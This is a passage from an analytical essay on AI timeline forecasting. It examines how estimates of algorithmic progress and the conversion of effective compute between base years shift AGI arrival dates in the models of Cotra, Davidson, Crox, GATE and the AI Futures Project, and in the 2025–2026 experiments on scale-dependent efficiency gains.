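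Crox entered the faster algorithmic rate, about 3× a year, by raising the growth of research inputs to 2.4× a year and leaving Davidson's r, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research, at 1.25 (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). Taken literally, that input growth is implausible, as Davidson would have been surprised by anything above 40% a year. But keeping input growth at the 20% a year he used for computer vision would require an r of about 6, above the range he considered. Although both choices give the same conversion factor for past years, a higher r makes progress accelerate much more sharply once AI does the research.

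### When the conversion factor cancels

Crox measured effective compute relative to 2022 algorithms, so he had to convert the compute of 2024 models into 2022 terms. His best-documented example was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Its published size and training data imply about 3 × 10^25 physical FLOP. Algorithmic progress of 3× a year, over the 2.6 years from the start of 2022 to the model's release, gives a factor of 17, so Crox converted this to 5 × 10^26 eFLOP. With a halving time of 2.5 years, the factor would be only 2 and the result about 6 × 10^25 eFLOP.

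The conversion is less certain for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the developers have not published the models' sizes. Crox roughly estimated their parameter counts from their prices, and got about 10^27 eFLOP for o1 and 5 × 10^26 eFLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Whether an eightfold disagreement about Llama affects the forecast depends on how the forecaster set the requirement. Crox set his at a multiple of existing models' effective compute. If the conversion factor is eight times too high, Llama's effective compute and the requirement are both eight times too high, and the ratio between them stays the same. The error does not cancel if the requirement is set independently of existing models, as Davidson's 10^36 was.

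The table shows both cases, measured from Llama for simplicity. The times assume that physical compute grows 4× a year and that algorithms keep improving at the rate in the column heading.

| | 3× a year | Halving every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B in 2022 terms | 5 × 10^26 eFLOP | 6 × 10^25 eFLOP |
| Requirement 5.3 OOM above Llama | 10^32 eFLOP | 1.2 × 10^31 eFLOP |
| Time to reach it | 4.9 years | 7.3 years |
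| Distance to a fixed 10^36 eFLOP | 9.3 OOM | 10.2 OOM |
| Time to reach it | 8.6 years | 14.1 years |

With the relative requirement, the two rates still give dates 2.4 years apart, entirely because of different assumptions about future progress. With the fixed requirement, the dates are 5.5 years apart. About one year of that gap comes from converting Llama's compute, and the rest comes from future progress. The arrival date therefore depends less on how much algorithms improved between 2022 and 2024 than on whether the same pace will continue.

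The cancellation works only if the forecaster uses one rate throughout, which Crox didn't do in one of his runs. When he changed the requirement alone, he entered 2 × 10^32 eFLOP, which he had calculated at 3× a year, into a simulation where algorithms still improved at Davidson's slow rate. At that rate, the same judgment about existing AI gives a requirement of about 2.4 × 10^31 eFLOP. In Davidson's results, each tenfold change in the requirement moved the date by roughly two years, so a consistent run might have given 2030 instead of 2032. Lowering the requirement therefore probably has a larger effect than Crox's dates suggest.

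### Alexander's retrospective on biological anchors

In February 2026 Scott Alexander used Crox's comparison on Astral Codex Ten to explain why Cotra's forecast now looked about twenty years too late. He thought Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation, but had assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year when the measured figure was 200%. He wrote that they expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year in total, but that it grew 10.7×. He concluded that correcting algorithmic progress alone "would have gotten it very close".

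A simple calculation can test this. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is 12.5 OOM below a requirement of 10^36. For the original forecast, the first column of results below uses Alexander's figure of 3.6× and the second uses Crox's 2.5×. Both columns use corrected rates of 3.6× a year for physical compute and 3× for algorithms, with dates counted from the start of 2020.

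| What is corrected | Original growth 3.6× a year | Original growth 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.5 years (2042) | 31.5 years (2051) |
| Physical compute only | 18.7 years (2038) | 18.7 years (2038) |
| Algorithmic progress only | 13.6 years (2033) | 16.5 years (2036) |
| Both | 12.2 years (2032) | 12.2 years (2032) |

The claim holds up well on Alexander's numbers. Correcting the algorithmic rate moves the forecast nine years earlier, and correcting physical compute as well moves it little more than another year.

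However, his 3.6× may be a mistake, because his essay gives it both as the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and as the measured growth of physical compute alone. Crox's 2.5× fits better with the original settings of Davidson's model, which imply growth of about 1.9× a year in physical compute and about 1.3× in algorithms. It also fits Davidson's reading of Cotra, which comes to 2.3× a year in total. If 2.5× is right, the forecasters also underestimated the growth of physical compute, by nearly a factor of two every year. Correcting only algorithmic progress then leaves the date four years too late, while correcting only physical compute leaves it more than six years too late, so the algorithmic rate was still the larger error.

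The calculation also leaves out Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. At 3× a year for 13.6 years, algorithms would contribute 6.5 OOM, but Cotra allowed only 3 OOM by 2100 for her medium-horizon estimate and 4 for her long-horizon one. With a limit of 3 OOM, correcting the rate in the first column shortens the forecast by one year instead of nine, because physical compute has to supply the other 9.5 OOM at its old pace. With a limit of 4 OOM, it shortens the forecast by about three years. Alexander's claim is therefore true of a simplified version of biological anchors, but probably not of Cotra's actual model unless one also raises the limits.

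Whether the 10^36 refers to 2020 or 2022 algorithms hardly matters here. If it refers to 2022 algorithms, as the website for Davidson's model states, the equivalent for 2020 algorithms is nine times higher, assuming algorithmic progress of 3× a year. At the corrected growth rate, that adds less than a year to the forecast.

All these dates assume constant growth, which is hard to believe for physical compute. A training run would need nearly 2 × 10^30 physical FLOP to reach 10^36 eFLOP in 2032. Crox expected energy supply to become a serious constraint at about 10^29 FLOP, and chip production and data at about 10^30. If training runs stop growing at 10^29 FLOP, algorithms have to provide the remaining 7 OOM, which takes until late 2034 at 3× a year and until about 2081 at 1.3×. The choice of rate matters far more in that case, although the faster rate might not last if researchers need ever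 more compute for their experiments.

Alexander also wrote that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone moved the date only to late 2034. Crox got 2030 by also lowering the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, based on his own judgment about what existing AI could automate.

This weakens another of Alexander's arguments. He thought Cotra's choice among her neural-network hypotheses mattered little next to algorithmic progress, because the whole distance was about twelve orders of magnitude. Her short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP and her long-horizon median of 10^38 FLOP are seven orders of magnitude apart. Even at 10.7× a year, that gap takes nearly seven years to cover, with arrival in 2027 or 2034. At 3.6× a year, it takes more than twelve years.

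### The reply to Alexander

A published reply to the essay argues that much of the recent speed-up came instead from reasoning models. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, which uses more computation each time someone runs the model (test-time compute). The reply cites estimates of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5, a 2.5-fold increase. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. A forecast based on training compute would miss progress from test-time compute even if it assumed the right rate of algorithmic progress.

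Alexander had considered the change and thought it was probably too small to show up on a scale of orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the world economy, can be used to estimate its size. By default, every 2 OOM of extra computation at run time can replace 1 OOM of training compute, up to a limit of 5 OOM of extra run-time computation. Developers can therefore gain at most 2.5 OOM of effective training compute, slightly more than the conversion from 2020 to 2025 if the compute required halves every eight months.

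If these defaults are roughly right, the effect is too large to ignore, but it is a one-time gain and not a new growth rate. At 10.7× a year, 2.5 OOM is 2.4 years of progress, which would explain only a small part of a twenty-year error. Run-time computation also costs money on every task, and a commenter on the reply noted that it can soon cost more than hiring people. The largest training runs were also still growing, since the reply's sources put GPT-4.5 at more than 10^26 FLOP.

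The reply's broader objection is to the method of multiplying several rough guesses. This can work well because the errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of between four and five. But every guess must have some connection to the thing it estimates. The reply questions whether Cotra's evolution hypothesis has one, because it consists almost entirely of the computation done by nematode worms, and treats its inclusion as a reason to distrust the others. Alexander responds that the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, and that the most plausible one gives nearly the same answer by itself. That supports the average, but it doesn't show that the middle estimate is any good.

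Guessing a growth rate is also riskier than guessing a fixed quantity because the error compounds. Over twelve years, the difference between 1.3× and 3× a year grows to more than 4 orders of magnitude. Averaging over anchors could not have corrected Cotra's rate, because all of her halving times were too long for language models.

Alexander's test of the corrected forecast is also weak because it compares the forecast's date with what forecasters expected in 2026, not with the arrival of AGI. Agreement with current opinion shows that the corrected model is no longer an outlier. It is not evidence that training AGI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or that effective compute will keep growing at 10.7× a year. The reply's argument about the compute requirement is stronger than Alexander's, but he is right that Cotra's error in the growth rate was large and that someone could have found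 it by examining that input more closely.

### GATE and a 2025 base year

Newer models avoid some of these problems by starting from a later base year. GATE starts its simulations in 2025 and sets algorithmic efficiency to 1 eFLOP per FLOP in that year, which makes 2025 its base year. In its documentation, Epoch AI gives an initial growth rate of 70% a year, or a doubling about every 16 months. Epoch AI knew of the estimates of eight- and nine-month doubling times, but expected slower progress on automating every task than on narrow benchmarks. Its range for the doubling time runs from eight months to about two years.

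Software efficiency in GATE may double in less than 16 months. An annual increase of 70% gives a 16-month doubling time, but GATE's equations use continuous growth, and the paper calibrates them by inserting 0.7 directly, which gives a doubling time of 12 months. The documentation uses the continuous convention for hardware, equating 27.5% a year with a doubling every 2.5 years. Over five years, software efficiency would grow by a factor of 14 with annual compounding, or 33 with continuous growth.

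The requirement has a larger inconsistency. GATE's default for automating all tasks is 10^36.5 eFLOP (about 3.2 × 10^36), which Epoch AI describes as a rough central estimate from Cotra. Her estimates are based on 2020 algorithms, but GATE's eFLOP are based on 2025 algorithms. Neither the paper nor the documentation mentions a conversion where it explains this parameter. The table shows the effect a conversion would have had.

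| Halving time from 2020 to 2025 | Conversion factor | 10^36.5 FLOP (2020) restated for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 4× | 7.9 × 10^35 |
| 16 months | 13.5× | 2.3 × 10^35 |
| 8 months | 181× | 1.7 × 10^34 |

The conversion factor does not cancel in GATE, because the model combines Cotra's requirement with a largest training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, taken from 2020s data, without converting between them. At GATE's own halving time of 16 months, the requirement is 1.1 OOM too high. With median settings the model reaches AGI in 2034, according to a later comparison by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Closing the gap between the largest run and the requirement in nine years implies growth of about 0.9 OOM a year, after allowing for the gain from run-time computation. The missing conversion would then delay AGI by a little over a year at a 16-month halving time, and by about two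 and a half years at eight months. The error is small next to the stated uncertainty, since Epoch AI allows the requirement to range from 10^33 to 10^41, but it makes every date later.

GATE also has a ceiling on algorithmic progress, by default 4 OOM above the 2025 level. Efficiency grows more slowly as it approaches the ceiling, and this effect alone halves the growth rate after a 100-fold gain. Epoch AI calls the figure highly speculative. It argues that algorithms have already improved by about 4 OOM since 2014, so another 4 seems more likely than not. It also compares the 10^36 FLOP requirement with the 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs in thirty years, which suggests that up to 12 OOM of improvement is possible. This comparison has the same problem with base years, because any algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2025 has already used up some of those 12 OOM.

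### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its compute requirement on METR's time horizons rather than on the brain. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes about half the time. The forecasters guess the time horizon of an AI that could do all the coding at a leading AI company, then extrapolate to estimate the effective compute needed to reach it.

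The model measures effective compute relative to the training methods of late 2025, when the forecast was made, so it needs no conversion from 2020. As in Crox's update, the requirement is a distance from existing models, so an error in past algorithmic progress largely cancels. An error in the future rate still affects the forecast, and in most of the simulations software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI.

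That rate varies with the supply of researchers and of compute for experiments, and rises as AI takes over more of the work. The forecasters could draw on several kinds of evidence for its starting value. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, written to inform an update of the group's earlier forecast AI 2027, begins with the language-model estimate, which it gives as 2.5 to 2.8× a year. It also lists a 40-fold annual fall in the price of running models at a fixed level of performance. The second figure can't replace the first because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins and does not directly measure progress in training.

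The model estimates effective compute from what AI systems can do, so it can imply much faster progress than either older forecast. One of the forecasters put the increase in effective compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 10,000-fold. If physical training compute rose 2.5-fold, as the reply to Alexander suggests, everything else contributed a factor of 4,000 in about 29 months, or roughly 30× a year. That includes gains from training models to reason and letting them reason for longer, which the 3× annual rate excludes. Dividing Cotra's requirement by a factor based on 30× a year would therefore mix two definitions of algorithmic progress.

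A faster rate does not always mean an earlier forecast. The AI Futures Project moved its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later than in AI 2027, mainly because it changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research. The group reports that Davidson's model, updated with data on compute and algorithms, gives median dates for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

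## The 2025 experiments on whether efficiency gains depend on scale

Most of the reruns apply one rate of algorithmic progress to training runs of every size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, revised a year later). They trained small language models with old and new methods and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Adding estimates from other papers, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, while Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time implies a 22,000-fold gain. They argue that most of the difference comes from two improvements that save more compute as training runs grow.

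### Compute-equivalent gain

If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is f. For example, a gain of 3 means the new method needs a third of the compute.

The conversion factor between the 2020 and 2025 baselines is also a compute-equivalent gain, with the 2020 algorithms as the old method and the 2025 algorithms as the new one. The conversion formula uses the same f for every C, but Gundlach and colleagues let f vary with C. They call an improvement scale-dependent if its gain changes with the size of the training run, and scale-invariant if it doesn't.

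### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. The team started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer built from current components and trained on web text. They replaced one component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, so these models were very weak.

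| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root schedule | Under 1.05× |

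The combined gain from several components is smaller than the product of their separate gains. When the team reverted four components at once to approximate the 2017 Transformer, the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the fitted curves showed only a 1.33-fold loss (2.7-fold when comparing individual training runs). The team explains that the components of a current model suit one another, so replacing one alone does more damage than replacing several together. Combining the improvements reported in separate papers would therefore overstate the total.

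For methods that were hard to test at this size, the team used other researchers' results. They credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, with at most a twofold gain. An inefficient way of dividing text into tokens can raise training costs by 68%, but they left this effect out of their totals because the evidence was too uncertain.

### Comparing old and new networks at several sizes

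The team then compared Transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading type of recurrent network before 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters for the Transformers, and fitted a power law to the best loss at each amount of compute:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Here 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. The LSTM needed about six times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. Reverting the Transformer's components to their 2017 versions barely changed the exponent, from 0.093 to 0.089, and changing the optimiser also had little effect on it.

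A general calculation shows why different exponents make the gain depend on scale. Let the old method's loss above the irreducible level be A × C^(−a) and the new method's be B × C^(−b). The two methods perform equally well when

A × C^(−a) = B × (C/f)^(−b)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, C disappears and the gain is constant. The gain grows with compute if b is larger than a and shrinks if b is smaller. With the exponents for the LSTM and the Transformer, 1 − a/b is 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

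As an invented example, suppose the old method's loss above the irreducible level is 10 × C^(−0.06) and the new method's is 24 × C^(−0.08), where C is compute in FLOP. With 10^23 FLOP, the old method's loss is 0.42 above that level. The new method reaches the same loss with 10^22 FLOP, an efficiency gain of 10. If the old method uses 10^26 FLOP instead, the gain is 56.

| Compute used by the old method (invented example) | Compute-equivalent gain |
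|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 1× |
| 10^23 FLOP | 10× |
| 10^26 FLOP | 56× |
| 10^30 FLOP | 560× |
| 10^35 FLOP | 10,000× |
| 10^41 FLOP | 310,000× |

A forecaster who measured the gain at 10^23 FLOP and applied it to a requirement of 10^35 FLOP would be wrong by a factor of 1,000, even if no new methods had been invented in the meantime. Below 10^19 FLOP, the new method would look worse than the old one.

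### How much of the 22,000-fold gain the experiments explain

The second scale-dependent improvement is Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing a training budget between parameters and data. The 2025 team calculated its effect from published scaling laws. Under the earlier rule, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), the number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of data grows as compute to the power 0.27. Under the newer rule, both grow at about the same rate. The two rules perform almost equally well at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments, but the older one falls further behind as training runs grow.

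The revised paper explains a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Because gains multiply, the last column gives each part's share of the logarithm of 22,000.

| Source of the gain | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 59% |
| Better division between parameters and data | 3.7× | 13% |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6× | 10% |
| Unexplained | 6.5× | 19% |

The paper's first version explained a larger gain, 6,930-fold, which left a 3.2-fold gap to Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold figure. That comparison understated the gap because the 6,930-fold gain covered 11 years, while Ho and colleagues' figure covered the nine years from 2014. At their rate of a halving every eight months, 11 years would bring a gain of about 93,000-fold. Per year, the first version found a gain of 2.23× and the revision implies about 2.1×, compared with Ho and colleagues' 2.83×.

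*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary from the team's laboratory, MIT FutureTech, attributes 91% of the total gain to the two scale-dependent changes. This percentage is also a share of the gain's logarithm, and it comes from the first version's estimate of a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, to which everything else contributed a factor of only 2.5. The summary puts the 2025 compute frontier at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but that figure follows the trend among notable models. Meta had already used more than 100 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. With that much compute, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would be about four times larger on the fitted curves.

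All these totals rely on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP each, and the curves must extend at least five more orders of magnitude, which Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls "heroically extrapolating". In the revised paper, the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The statistical errors on the exponents are much smaller than 25%, but the main uncertainty comes from the choice of data and training settings. With different data and a different tokenizer, Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.154 for Transformers.

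The LSTM's settings matter in particular because researchers have published very little on how to scale LSTMs. For one LSTM, turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The team also tested a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse than the one-layer version they used. Other adjustments might still narrow the gap further, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

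The experiments also leave out better training data. The team trained and tested every model on the same kind of web text, so their losses don't measure what better text would add. They cite a study in which one carefully filtered dataset made training 10 times as efficient, though most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay from 2026, compares improvements in models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in public datasets since 2019. It says the "naive" reading is that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering, but data could plausibly account for much of the unexplained gap. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

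### From existing models to 10^30 FLOP and beyond

A conversion from 2020 to 2025 should exclude the gain from the Transformer, the largest item in the table, because 2020 algorithms already use it. Dividing the 22,000-fold total gain by the Transformer's 352 leaves about 62-fold over nine years, equivalent to halving the required compute every 18 months. The five-year conversion factor would then be about 10, or 1 OOM, instead of 181. This correction is rough, because the 352 is an extrapolation and the calculation assumes that the remaining progress was steady. The same correction with Ho and colleagues' smaller estimate for the Transformer left a factor of about 74.

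The rule for dividing compute dates from between the two base years, and its effect is very large at the scale of the forecasts. The team's formula gives a gain of about 7-fold at 10^23 FLOP, 11,000-fold at 10^30 and 3.6 million-fold at 10^35. Taken literally, this correction alone would lower a requirement of 10^35 FLOP by more than 6 orders of magnitude.

That would be a strange way to restate a forecast. Kaplan and colleagues' rule came partly from small experiments, and anyone preparing a training run of 10^35 FLOP would probably have noticed the problem. Davidson's definition of "2020 algorithms" also gives the experts of 2020 time to experiment. If they find the better rule, it already counts as part of "2020 algorithms", and the conversion should leave it out. Cotra's neural-network estimates don't need the correction either, since the newer rule raises them. At this scale, the conversion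 factor depends heavily on what we assume experts in the base year could have worked out themselves.

Other improvements since 2020 may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models that found gains growing with compute, one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20. Both are well above the twofold limit that Gundlach and colleagues used. It also cites a paper that found the opposite pattern for data filtering, which helps small training runs but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. A factor measured on existing models could therefore be too small or too large for the forecasts, which cover 10^30 to 10^41 FLOP, and no experiment comes close to that range.

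### Growing compute and passing time

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress comes from growing compute rather than a steady supply of new ideas. The training compute of leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year. If a new method's advantage over an old one increases with scale, the new method will appear to improve every year even if nobody changes it.

They illustrate this with a series of identical mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because the team assumes the gain over those stays at twofold. A 2020 Transformer would also benefit from the extra compute, so a conversion from a 2020 baseline shouldn't count the widening gap between Transformers and LSTMs as progress.

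The effect of slower compute growth follows from the same numbers. A gain of 63% a year with compute growing 4.2-fold means that efficiency relative to the LSTM rises as compute to the power 0.34. The halving time from this source alone is then

halving time in years = 0.693 / (0.34 × ln G)

where G is the yearly growth of compute. At 4.2-fold growth the result is 17 months. If compute only doubled each year, the halving time would be 35 months, and if compute stopped growing, this source would contribute nothing.

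Forethought makes a similar comparison using the paper's first set of figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold with compute growing over the period, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers. The scale-invariant improvements alone would double efficiency about every six years, slower than any rate Cotra assumed, though that rate excludes better data and post-training.

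A slowdown in compute growth could therefore push back forecast dates in two ways, by reducing both physical compute and the efficiency gains that depend on it. The most affected forecasts are those that assume training runs level off while algorithms continue to improve 3× a year. Limits on the size of training runs would also stay effective for longer than the eight-month rate suggests.

But past rates at constant compute may be a poor guide to future ones. Forethought argues that larger training runs make new kinds of improvement worth finding. If an algorithm has a large advantage at high compute, it is also easier to discover at that scale, because even a badly tuned version will beat the old method. On this view, research at 10^32 FLOP might find many improvements that would have looked useless at 10^27. Training models to reason may be one such improvement, since it seems to work poorly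 on small models, but nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with scale.

### Running the conversion backwards

A valid conversion factor should also work in reverse. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, used this to object to Cotra's forecast. He took her halving time as two to three years and calculated that, at that rate, a network built with 2017 techniques, but without the Transformer, should match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. A program using 2006 methods should play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

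Yudkowsky put the implied gain from 2006 to 2021 at about 50-fold, or a halving of the compute needed every 2.7 years. If so, methods from before deep learning should match any 2021 result when given 50 times the compute. He thought this plainly false, because those methods had no good way to use that much compute. In 2006 deep networks were very hard to train, and making them wider helped little. A leading entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to get better results by training one larger model.

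The later experiments support him on GPT-2. Forethought reports the paper's original estimate that an LSTM needed about 91 times as much compute as a Transformer even at 2017 scale. GPT-2 used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, if one accepts Davidson's assumption that GPT-3 used 100 times as much. If the fitted curves are extended to that point, an LSTM would need several hundred times as much compute as a Transformer. A faster constant rate doesn't account for this gap, because halving the compute needed every eight months gives a factor of only 8 between 2017 and 2019.

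In one reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander reads Cotra's rate as covering normal progress in algorithms but not paradigm shifts, such as the arrival of deep learning. This answers the historical test but makes the conversion factor less useful for long-range forecasts. Someone converting from 2020 to 2025 can check whether a new paradigm arrived in between, but a forecaster looking to 2050 or 2100 has to assume none will, or allow for one separately. Yudkowsky expected new paradigms to lower the compute requirement, though he conceded that he couldn't predict when they would come.

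Mark Xu, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten, replied differently. He suggested that each algorithm improves with more compute over a certain range, after which returns diminish steeply. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one may save only a modest amount of compute. Its main benefit is that it keeps improving at scales where the old one has stalled. Xu would credit most of that progress to compute, even though the new algorithm made the compute useful. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that such different algorithms would all follow one smooth relation between compute and performance.

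Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a program from about 20 years later. The newer program could have won in 1995 with about 50 times less compute than Fritz used, which means the compute needed halved every three and a half years. But Christiano found that "you basically just can't scale" the older algorithms to the 2015 standard. The conversion factor of 50 therefore applies to the 1995 level of play, and there may be no such factor for the 2015 level.

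The same could be true of a requirement of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That figure assumes those algorithms would produce transformative AI given enough compute. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Later language models have improved much further, but they also used better data and new kinds of training, not just more compute, so they don't show what 2020 methods could have done alone. If those methods would have stalled before reaching transformative AI, no finite amount of compute would have been enough in 2020, and there would be no 2020 requirement to convert to a later baseline.

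## Estimates from benchmark performance, 2025 and 2026

The eight-month estimate and the MIT experiments both measure how well a model predicts text, so they miss most of what developers gain from training it further after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

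Benchmarks, standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, do reflect that gain. Most benchmark-based estimates of algorithmic progress exceed 3× a year, and the highest would make 2025 algorithms almost nine orders of magnitude more efficient than those of 2020.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A single benchmark rarely shows a long trend, because models soon score close to 100% on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and four co-authors at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Suppose one model was tested only on an easy benchmark, another only on a hard one, and a third on both. The third model's scores show how much harder the hard benchmark is, which allows a comparison of the other two models.

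The team assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The team fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. This gap is small for two such different models, and harder tests separate them more clearly.

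The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the best models' steady rise of 0.55 units a year is a finding rather than an assumption.

### From capability scores to a yearly rate

To separate algorithms from compute, the team used a second equation:

C = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

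The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation had four models of different sizes, trained with the same methods, so differences within it should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute requirement therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year, which means it halves every 4.6 months. If that rate had held from 2020 to 2025, the conversion factor would be about 7,800, or 3.9 OOM, and a requirement of 10^35 FLOP would fall to 1.3 × 10^31.

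The team's range for the yearly rate is 1× to 50×. Over five years, this gives anything from no change to a factor of about 300 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, because a low k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute accounts for less of the observed improvement, which leaves more for algorithms, and each remaining unit of capability is equivalent to more compute. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×. The team distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

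They also estimated k from every model with known training compute. This gave 0.22 and a rate of 2.7× a year, almost exactly the eight-month halving time estimated in 2024. But 2.7× is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted to all of them counts some of the benefit of the algorithms as an effect of compute. At the other extreme, they used the models with the best algorithms at each date, even if those weren't the most capable, and got 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

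All of these estimates assume that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training by the same factor at every scale, and the team had too little data to test this.

### Stretching the rate back to 2020

The main dataset starts in 2023, so it covers only the last two of the five years between the baselines. When the team added the few earlier models they had, the estimated growth of the best models fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, an updated version of the same scale, began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. Part of that growth comes from compute, but the acceleration is still a reason not to apply a 2023–2025 rate to earlier years.

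A more cautious calculation applies the eight-month halving time to the three years to 2023 and 6× a year to the next two. This gives a factor of 23 × 36, or about 800, which is 2.9 OOM instead of 3.9.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44× in six years, which is 1.9× a year, or only 24× over five years.

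The factor of 24 is less than a three-hundredth of 7,800. Some of the difference arises because Patel and Han left out post-training and used only published methods. Their models were also small, and some improvements bring little or no benefit in small training runs, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* The factor is therefore probably too low for the largest models. However, it is the only one of these benchmark estimates that measures 2020 to 2022 at all closely.

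Conversions to base years after 2025 may need a faster rate. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so algorithmic progress didn't speed up sevenfold, but the change makes a constant rate hard to defend for a conversion from 2025 to 2027.

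### Catching up with an existing model

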